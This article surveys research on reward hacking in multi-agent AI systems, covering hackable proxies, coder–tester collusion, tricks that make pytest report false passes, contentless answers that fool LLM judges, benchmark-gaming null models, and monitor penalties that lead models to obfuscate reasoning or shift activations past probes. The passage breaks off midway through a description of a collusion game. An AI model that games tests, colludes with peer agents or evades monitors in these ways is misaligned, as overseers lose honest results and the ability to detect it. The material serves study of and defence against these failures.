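# Reward hacking in multi-agent AI systems: how agents exploit proxy objectives when they act on each other's outputs

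## What reward hacking is, and what changes when agents depend on each other

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a system's score without accomplishing what the score stands for. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a program tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) based on the results, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Designers can rarely express what they want as a number, so they reward something they can measure, and sometimes the program finds a way to raise the measurement without doing the task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. It also gives a human example, in which universities rejected their best-qualified applicants to look selective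 and raise their ratings. The general pattern, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Most current work on the problem concerns large language models and the *agents* that developers build on them. An agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, write files and send messages, and chooses its next step based on the results. Developers increasingly have several agents work together, with one planning, another writing the program, a third testing it and a fourth assigning tasks. One agent's output then helps determine another agent's score, so an agent may game its score by influencing what another agent produces.

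The *true objective* is what the designers want done, and the *proxy* is the measurable stand-in that they reward or act on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the proxies for language models by where the score comes from. It may come from a reward model, which developers train to predict human preferences; from a second language model acting as a *judge* of the *worker*, the agent whose output is being scored; or from an automatic check, such as a set of software tests. All of these lose information. A test suite covers only some of a program's requirements, a judge misses some kinds of errors, and a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a sound proof and a fabricated one the same score when both reach the same answer.

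### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. A *policy* is a rule that fixes how likely an agent is to take each action in each situation, and J(π) is the reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable, over a given set of policies in a given environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

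Some change of behaviour, in other words, raises the score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, while cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both. Switching from the first plan to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such switch exists. Leaving rooms out doesn't make the proxy hackable as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single rewarded room.

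Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can randomise among its options, and neither the true objective nor the proxy is constant, the pair is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically. This rules out any non-constant proxy that simplifies the true objective by ranking some policies differently. The argument is simplest when the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start and then stick to one of two policies. Suppose it plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture rises from the lowest to the highest on both measures. Any other policy π therefore matches the mixture at some λ = α in true value and at some λ = β in proxy value. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than π on one measure and lower on the other, which makes the pair hackable. So if the pair is unhackable, α equals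 β for every policy, and the proxy orders policies exactly as the true objective does.

With a finite list of policies, safe and simpler proxies exist as long as the policies do not all fall on one line when plotted by how often they visit each situation and take each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition, which the original theorem lacked. Two policies always fall on one line, and a proxy that ranks one above the other can only agree with the true objective or contradict it. Whether a proxy is safe therefore depends on which behaviours are available, and this part of the theory matters most once several agents are involved.

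The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues concede. One bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever come across it, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked. In another respect the definition is too lenient. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automatic revision of an agent's instructions raised a judge's pass rate for the agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised agent had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at finding defects did not change. This revision does not satisfy the second inequality, because the true result got no worse, but it was not progress either. Experimenters mostly use a broader definition, in which a reward hack is any behaviour that raises the proxy without serving the true objective.

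### When one agent's output enters another's score

One can write a lone agent's proxy as R(o), a function of its output o. In a team, agent i's proxy becomes Rᵢ(oᵢ, o₋ᵢ), where oᵢ is agent i's output and o₋ᵢ is the outputs of all the other agents. The definition of hackability still applies, but it holds the environment fixed, and that environment now includes other agents, which can change.

The other agent may be a judge whose verdict is the score. It may be a partner that shares the reward, or one that approves agent i's work and has its own work approved in return. It may be a source of methods, because agent i reads its code, plans or notes. Or it may choose which agents get work, as an *orchestrator* does when it assigns jobs based on past scores.

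Suppose a team of AI agents has 100 programming jobs. An orchestrator distributes the jobs, a planner writes a plan for each one, a coder writes the program, and a tester reads the program and runs an automatic check. The company counts a job as done when the tester accepts it, and rewards both the coder and the tester based on that count. An honest coder solves 50 jobs, and the check passes only those. The coder can also add a file that makes the check report success whatever the program does. Preparing the file leaves less effort for solving the jobs, so a coder that uses it solves only 40, but gets 50 of the 60 unsolved jobs past the check. A tester that reads the code spots the file and rejects those 50.

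| Coder | Tester | Jobs accepted (measured) | Jobs solved (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | reads the code | 50 | 50 |
| hacks | reads the code | 40 | 40 |
| honest | accepts unread | 50 | 50 |
| hacks | accepts unread | 90 | 40 |

While the tester reads, measured and true success agree and the coder's proxy is unhackable. The proxy becomes hackable once the tester stops reading, even though the coder and its options haven't changed. Starting from the top row, neither agent can raise its score by changing alone, but both gain 40 jobs if they change together. They can get there without any agreement, because a tester that stops reading while the coder is honest saves work and loses nothing on its own score. After that, the coder can raise its score by hacking. When two or more agents jointly satisfy a proxy at the expense of the true objective, it is usually called *collusion*. *PROVE*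 (2026) describes pairs of real agents that drift into collusion as feedback builds up in their memory.

Suppose the orchestrator now has two coders, one honest and one that hacks, and a tester that has stopped reading submissions. If each coder gets half the jobs, the team's measured success is 70% and its true success is 45%. The orchestrator sees that one coder scores 90% and the other 50%, so it sends 80% of the jobs to the higher scorer. Measured success rises to 82% and true success falls to 42%, even though neither coder has changed and the orchestrator is doing its job. The planner then looks through accepted submissions, mistakes the extra file for part of the standard set-up, and writes it into every plan. The honest coder follows its plan, which brings the team's measured success to 90% and its true success to 40%.

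In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) built teams of this kind from real models, and saw both orchestrators that favoured hacking agents and plans that carried a hack from one role to another. Real teams have no "solved" column to look up, so the researchers needed a second measurement. Their *leaky evaluator* is pytest, a common Python testing tool, which runs the submitted code and loads submitted configuration files. A submission can fool it by ending the test run early with a success code, by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, or by including a configuration file that rewrites failures as passes. Their *strict evaluator* blocks all three tricks by calling the program directly in a separate process and comparing the text of its answers with the expected text. Hu and colleagues count a confirmed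 hack only if the submission contains one of the known tricks, passes the leaky evaluator and fails the strict one. This count is conservative, and the strict score is itself a proxy, because some of the models also wrote expected test answers straight into the program, which gets past the strict evaluator too.

### Hacks learned in training and hacks that arise in context

An agent can acquire reward hacking by two routes. One is training, where reward changes the model's *weights*, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, so the model keeps the habit wherever it runs. When Hu and colleagues trained four open models on hard programming tasks against the leaky evaluator, with instructions that described the tricks, the measured pass rate rose while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Instructions that forbade the tricks delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent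 it.

In the other route, the weights stay fixed and feedback accumulates in the conversation. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay and commented on it, the author revised it, and the loop ran five times from each of 23 essays by human applicants. Human raters scored every version by the same rubric, one essay at a time. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw each essay by itself gave scores close to the human ones, which suggests that the accumulated conversation caused the gap. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but was not statistically significant when one saw more than the other. The effect was milder with GPT-4.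 Both roles always used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with two different models.

In-context feedback can also lead a model to hacks it would almost never find without it. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested this by showing models their reward, asking them to reflect and letting them try again in the same conversation. One task rewarded the model only if it edited a checklist to mark unfinished research steps as done. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but did it in 2% of the conversations with reflection, and the rate among the other models reached 97%. McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on high-scoring outputs from such conversations. In two of three runs, the trained model occasionally edited its own reward function, which never happened after training on single attempts. The runs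 were small and the tasks rewarded only gaming, so the result is evidence that training can make a model keep hacking behavior it first found in context, but it is little guide to how often this would happen in ordinary training.

The influence also runs the other way, from the tests to the model. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 programming problems. Over several turns, they showed six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, failing tests, some correct and some wrong. The models could not change the tests, and all six got worse over the turns. Blatant shortcuts were mostly rare. More often, a model reinterpreted the problem until the wrong test made sense. A model can do this without intending to cheat, because a wrong test looks much like evidence of a bug. Reinforcement learning on ordinary feedback raised the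 number of such errors in one small model, Qwen3 8B, from 229 to 855. When wrong tests were mixed into the training data, the number was only 85.

For teams of agents, the important middle case is text that outlasts the conversation. Wahi treats stored instructions and memory as a separate route, alongside weights and the selection of outputs. A misleading explanation in one exchange may spoil one answer, but in a *shared record* (a memory, code store or log through which agents see earlier work) it affects every job that draws on it. People can at least read and delete such text. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a crude example. Result files from earlier evaluation runs remained in the workspace, and later agents opened them, found the expected answer for the current case and copied it word for word. The developers noticed because the agents passed a test case that could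 only be passed by cheating.

### Manheim's multi-agent forms of Goodhart's law

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) classified failure modes before language-model agents were in use. He started with four ways a single optimiser's metric can diverge from its goal. The metric may be noisy, so that selecting extreme scores selects for error. The model behind the metric may omit factors that matter only at the extremes. The system may behave differently past some threshold. Or the optimiser may misunderstand cause and effect, so that its actions break the link between the metric and the goal.

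With several agents he adds five forms. In *accidental steering*, each agent changes a quantity by less than the dangerous amount, but the changes add up to more than that amount. His real-world example is two pricing programs on Amazon that, by reacting to each other, raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. *Coordination failure* is waste among agents with compatible goals, for example when they put effort into capturing a resource instead of using it. In *adversarial optimisation*, an opponent exploits flaws in a victim's model. For instance, the opponent may see the victim's metric and then choose its behaviour so that the victim's selections serve the opponent. *Input spoofing and filtering* means supplying false evidence or hiding true evidence. *Goal co-option* means directly altering the victim's reward function, labels or output.

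The later evidence mainly concerns adversarial optimisation, input spoofing and co-option. A worker that persuades a judge to give it a high mark is spoofing the judge's input, and a configuration file that turns failed tests into passes is a clear case of co-option. A hacking coder that wins jobs from an orchestrator fits the structure of adversarial optimisation, although the coder need not intend to exploit the orchestrator. Accidental steering is the nearest match for a shortcut that spreads by innocent copying, but it matches only loosely, because Manheim's agents affect a shared quantity and do not learn methods from each other. Coordination failure is the least related to gaming a score.

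Manheim deliberately leaves collusion, where agents coordinate to manipulate a system, off his list. He also defines the harm as damage to an agent's own goal caused by the actions of others. In a team of language models, though, the goal usually belongs to the designers, and every agent in the bottom row of the table above is doing well by its own measure.

### How often a lone agent hacks

Judging whether teams make reward hacking worse requires a rate for single agents. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs with files and tools, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through server logs. Each job had an honest solution and a shortcut, such as a folder of precomputed answers beside the input or a checker that looked only at the format of a report. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.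 DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training, but the later training used mainly worked examples for V3 and reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. V3 exploited shortcuts in only 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of task. Because the whole later stage of training differs between the two models, the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap.

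These rates depend heavily on circumstances. On harder versions of the jobs, with the same shortcuts available, R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, and the rates of the two models at zero rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. These increases were too small to be individually significant, but no model's rate fell. In chains of dependent jobs, the rate jumped at the fifth step, the first at which the agent could not check its own result against the grader's criteria. Stricter checking and less access to files cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant drop in real success. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none of them worked with another agent.

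A low rate of hacking per attempt is also less reassuring in a system that makes many attempts and keeps the ones that score best. If attempts are independent and 0.6% of them are hacks, a pool of 100 has about a 45% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰), and selecting by the proxy score provides no basis for rejecting it.

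## Gaming a model that grades or monitors the work

In almost any system where one model grades another, a worker produces answers and a judge scores them. The simplest systems keep the highest-scoring answer, while others train the worker to produce more answers like it. The judge's score can be written as s = q + e, where q is the answer's true quality and e is the judge's error. An answer can win because q is high or because e is high. Selection depends only on their sum, so answers that the judge overrates are overrepresented among the winners. Training repeats this selection thousands of times, each time on a worker that already leans towards the kinds of answers that won before.

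The damage depends on what kind of errors the judge makes. Suppose they are pure noise, unrelated to anything in the answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case. When quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores x above average has an expected quality of

x · Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

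above average, where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the judge's errors vary as much as the answers' quality does, half of every gain in score is real. The score exaggerates how good the winner is, but choosing a higher score never makes the expected result worse.

For true quality to fall as the score rises, the judge's errors have to include rare, extreme mistakes or follow a pattern, so that one type of answer scores too high and the worker can produce more of it. Gao and colleagues expect patterned errors to cause most of the harm, and give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge will have learned to reward length and will keep doing so far beyond the point where it helps.

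### How far a judge's score can be pushed

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from those comparisons and served as the proxy. The researchers then optimised a language model against the proxy in two ways and checked the results with the gold model. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model's weights to raise the proxy's score.

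They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the worker's answers had moved from where they started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of KL, the average gold score R followed these curves:

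Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores and is 0 for the original worker. For best-of-n, α is the initial rate at which true quality improves, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both depend on the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller β. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of optimisation.

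The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Take α = 1 and β = 0.3, which are illustrative values and not measurements:

| Answers per question (n) | KL | d | True score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.40 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

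The first ten answers bring most of the benefit. True quality starts to fall after about 43 answers, and with 60,000, the one the proxy selects is little better than one picked at random. The proxy's score rises throughout the table because adding answers cannot lower the highest score in the pool, so anyone watching only the proxy would miss the fall in true quality.

Gao and colleagues settled on the formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula predicted the results well. The formula describes averages, and results for single questions are less regular. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.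 From 30,000 it picked an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is itself a proxy for what people want, and the experiment can't measure how much it differs from what they want.

Several other results bear on how to limit the damage. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A worker with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true quality peaked at almost the same distance, so in this small comparison the more capable worker did not exploit the judge sooner. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original worker had the same effect as stopping early. Replacing the judge during training looks more promising. If developers retrain the reward model k times, each time on the worker's current answers, the reinforcement learning formula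 predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay constant between rounds and that the distances add up.

They also warned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

Later work has extended the curves to other training methods and related them to the amount of data used to train the judge. Some methods skip the reward model and train the worker directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Over-optimisation therefore occurs even without an explicit judge. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and quality but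 did not stop the over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the judge's training data contains M comparisons, each prompt makes a share p of all possible answers relevant, and the worker may move at most a distance K, measured as KL. The gain in true quality is then at most

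σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The second term arises because the data covers a limited number of answers. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and on average 2pM of those suit the prompt. The data contains no information about any other answer. No method can do better than picking the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve grows only as σ√(2 ln N). Once K passes the logarithm of the number of useful comparisons, more optimisation adds no true quality and risks over-optimisation.

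Adding data therefore helps only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(ln M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality when the comparisons were clean, and about 95% to 96% when noise had reversed a third of them. For the smallest judge, the results did not show whether √(ln M) or ln M fit better. The experiments selected and reweighted finished answers but did not train a worker, and the theorem bounds peak quality but does not describe how quality declines after the peak.

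The optimisation that a judge faces in a team is easy to underestimate. Suppose ten copies of a worker each submit 100 answers to the same judge, and the system keeps the answer with the highest judge score. Each worker stays close to the peak in the table above, but the judge selects from 1,000 answers, so the expected true score falls from 0.82 to 0.66.

### Answers that pass without doing the task

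The curves bend gradually, but failure can be abrupt when the judge is a general-purpose language model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a worker model on reasoning problems, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used the question and a reference answer to decide whether each response was correct. The worker's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It had stopped solving the problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

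Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten such contentless responses, including a colon and a single blank space, on five sets of questions. They also measured how well each judge agreed with human graders on ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with humans | Contentless responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one set |
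|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's judgments match human judgments almost as well as GPT-4o's do, yet it accepts an empty response two times out of three. The smaller Qwen model matches human judgments less well but is much harder to fool. Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring its agreement with humans, which can miss this weakness completely because ordinary test sets contain few blank answers. But when a worker model is trained against the judge, a response that earns full marks for no work becomes more common as soon as the worker produces it once.

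The judges in the last two rows are versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with specialised training. Multi-sub RM was trained on 160,000 graded responses, and Master-RM-7B on the same responses plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. The graded responses alone cut the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the extra examples removed most of what was left. Neither set of training data reduced agreement with humans. The test used a fixed list of responses, so it doesn't show how often a worker that keeps searching for new ones could fool these judges.

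Simpler fixes were unreliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the large Qwen model's error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the small one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question, so that the judge could only compare the response with the reference, cut the large model's rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended questions, where a judge often needs to see the question to grade the response, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

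Judges that compare two answers have also failed. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question, in three public rankings where GPT-4 was the judge. Texts containing only self-praise or a request for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a ranking based on 805 instructions. A text that imitated the layout of the judge's own form, so that the judge misread which answers it was comparing, won 76.8%. Tuning the opening of this text with an automatic search raised its win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. The tuning used other, public instructions, so the text worked on questions it had not been tuned on.

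AlpacaEval adjusts its results to stop models from gaining an advantage with long answers, which judges tend to favour. The null model gamed the judge with a short text, so the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

People designed this attack for a judge that is now old, and plain flattery failed, which suggests that a worker would not easily have found the attack by chance. But the last step in designing it was a search that tried variations and kept those the judge rated higher. Reinforcement learning against a judge is a similar search with many more attempts.

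A model can game a checker that works exactly as designed. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), the model was given descriptions of some trains and their cars, told which trains were eastbound, and asked for a rule that explained why, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". An automatic checker tested whether the model's output gave every listed train the right label, so a bare list of the eastbound trains could pass without containing any rule.

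To catch this, Helff and colleagues checked each output a second time after renaming all the trains and cars. Renaming breaks an output that only lists the old names, but not a real rule about colour. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes the original (leaky) check but fails the renamed (strict) one. The method needs only the model's final output, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

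The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had gone through reinforcement learning with automatic checks, produced shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced none. Of the 498 shortcuts across all models, 458 came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. Shortcuts also increased with more reasoning. On the same tasks, GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some outputs put the list in the form of a rule. Helff and colleagues see this as a possible sign of concealment, but the instructions had asked for a rule, so the model may only have been following the format.

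Models from different families differ in much more than their training method, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of the same base model, one against the leaky evaluator and one against the strict one. With the leaky evaluator, a gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept growing. With the strict evaluator, it stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the leaky evaluator caused the shortcuts, at least for this type of puzzle. It also suggests a remedy, which is to train against a stricter evaluator. That remedy was unavailable for the essay and chat judges, because few tasks outside logic and programming have a second check that is easy to run and close to complete.

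### How a writer and a judge drift together

Training and sampling a large pool of candidates both take many attempts. Pan and colleagues used neither in their five-round essay loop, but the model's grades still rose and diverged from the human grades.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the judge stays fixed while the worker changes. In the essay loop, both can change because the judge's comments and the writer's revisions accumulate in their shared conversation. The error in s = q + e then depends on the round. In the first round, the judge has only the essay and the grading criteria. By the fifth, it can also see its earlier comments and is grading an essay written to satisfy them. It may give credit for following those comments even if the advice was bad, while the writer treats satisfying them as the task. Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their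 finding that the gap was clearest when writer and judge had seen the same number of earlier rounds.

Using a fresh copy of the judge should remove an error caused by the conversation, as it largely did for the essays. But every copy has the same weights, so an error caused by the weights will remain. For example, each new copy of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct will accept "Solution" as an answer about as often as the last one did.

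Wang and colleagues use the term *evaluator–policy co-adaptation* for the broader case in which a worker and a judge adapt to each other over training. They argue that the two often develop shared blind spots instead of removing them, particularly when one model's verdicts supply the training signal for another, because the worker then learns the judge's biases along with its standards. They propose this hypothesis in a survey to connect many separate results.

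Repeated revision can produce the same gap when the score comes from a measurement rather than a model's judgment. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes as an appendix an earlier study of agents that repeatedly rewrote code to improve a performance measure that took little compute. The measure improved without any improvement in the real task in 73.8% of attempts to speed up programs for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts at a set of algorithm problems. These figures count all such gains, so they don't show whether an agent was trying to cheat.

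### When a monitor's verdict enters the reward

A monitor reads another agent's actions or reasoning and flags misconduct. While its verdict goes only to a person, training does not push the worker to change the verdict. Developers may be tempted to go further and subtract a penalty whenever the monitor raises a flag:

reward = task score − λ · m

Here m is the monitor's verdict and λ is the weight of the penalty. A worker can now raise its reward by giving up the hack, or by keeping it and lowering m. Training favours whichever is easier to find. The monitor now acts as another judge, so it can fail in all the ways that judges do.

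The stakes are highest when the monitor reads a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because this can reveal a hack that is hard to spot in the finished work. *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied penalties based on this reasoning. According to the summary in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), the penalties can fail to stop the hacking and lead to obfuscated reasoning, which no longer shows what the model is doing. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to protect it, since Drori and colleagues (2026) reported that penalties on the output alone can also obfuscate the chain of thought. One plausible reason is that the same weights produce both, so training a model to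 keep something out of its answers also makes it less likely to appear in its reasoning.

Wong and colleagues studied how to train with a monitor while causing less of this damage. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, without a chain of thought, so their monitors worked on the model's answers or its internal state. In the main experiment, the model solved programming problems and could submit code that replaced the function that ran its tests. Nobody told the model about this loophole, and without a monitor all ten training runs ended in hacking. A run counted as hacking if exploits outnumbered correct answers or if correct answers fell below half their original rate.

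They tried two kinds of monitor: a larger language model, Qwen3 235B, that judged each submission, and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Both had looked accurate before training began, but most runs still ended in hacking when either one supplied a penalty. The model trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and the model trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer than the model did when it trained on a version of the task without the loophole.

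A comparison with artificial monitors suggests why. Wong and colleagues knew which submissions were hacks, so they could build monitors whose only errors were inserted at random. The worker cannot learn to exploit random errors. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as the real monitors or better, even though the real monitors' measured accuracy was at least as high. The same distinction between harmless noise and harmful patterns appears in the formula at the start of this section.

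In the programming task, passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag from the monitor subtracted 3. If the monitor makes random errors and is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and is wrongly flagged 10% of the time, so it earns more, at 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points. The two earn the same when the monitor is right about 83% of the time, or 75% if honest attempts succeed half the time. A real monitor's accuracy isn't fixed like this, because training changes the submissions it checks.

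Wong and colleagues found that certain features of a submission were associated with mistakes by the judge, and that several of them became more common in hacks when the judge's verdict counted towards the reward. One rose from 5% of hacks to 29%. Each feature alone correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes (about −0.1 or closer to zero), so no single trick explains the failure. With the probe, the model at first exploited mistakes that the probe had been making all along. After hacking had become common, the model's internal activations also shifted, so that the probe gave a text a lower score than it would have given the same text in the original model. Earlier work had found such shifts when the probe was the main part of the reward or when training adjusted the weights directly against it, but here an ordinary penalty was enough.

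Some changes helped, but most had drawbacks. Light penalties did not stop the hacking at all. Heavier ones suppressed more of it but increased the shift in the activations, and in the harshest setting 40% of the runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers. Dropping flagged submissions from the training data instead of penalising them prevented the shift in activations with the probe, although some hacking still got through. It brought no benefit with the judge.

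A stronger judge also helped. The four judges that Wong and colleagues compared were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict improved Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

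The most effective monitor was a probe trained on hacks from earlier runs of the same task. When Wong and colleagues repeated those exact runs with the probe in place, the model did not hack and its activations did not shift. In new runs that used the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted as much as they had with an ordinary probe. A developer who relied on the low hacking rate would not notice that the monitor was degrading. Building such a probe requires letting the model hack first, and repeating identical runs is probably too expensive for large models.

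Making the problems easier reduced hacking and required no change to the monitor. When the model could already solve 49% of the problems, instead of 20%, only 60% of the unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and the hacking began about 70 training steps later. Based on the arithmetic above, this may be because honest work earns more when it succeeds more often. The drawback is that developers usually want to train a model on problems it can't yet solve.

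Wong and colleagues then combined these measures in two other tasks. They lowered the threshold for a flag, added easier problems, and used either a stronger judge or a probe that removed flagged answers. In a medical chat task, the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The combined measures reduced this by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the incentive. Performance did not fall with the judge, and it fell by 1.2 points with the probe. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the model learned to invent facts. The improved judge reduced this by 86 points, while the original judge had not reduced it at all. The improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model trained.

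Across all the tasks, no method eliminated reward hacking without losing some performance. The researchers also knew every loophole in advance, which developers normally do not. A larger model might find subtler ways around a monitor than one with 4 billion parameters.

In three runs where training had reduced Qwen3 235B's accuracy by 43%, Wong and colleagues gave the same submissions to three judges that had played no part in the training. Accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. A second monitor that is kept out of the reward avoids direct training pressure, but it can still lose much of its accuracy if it shares the weaknesses of the monitor the worker trained against.

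## Agents that approve each other's work without checking it

Unlike a judge that only grades other agents' work, two agents that review each other and share a reward have an incentive to be lenient, because each can raise its own score by approving its partner's work.

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built a game to study this situation in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Two copies of a model, named Alice and Bob, play ten episodes. Each episode has four steps:

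1. Each agent does a task of its own, such as testing whether a Python function matches its specification or looking something up in a database.
2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
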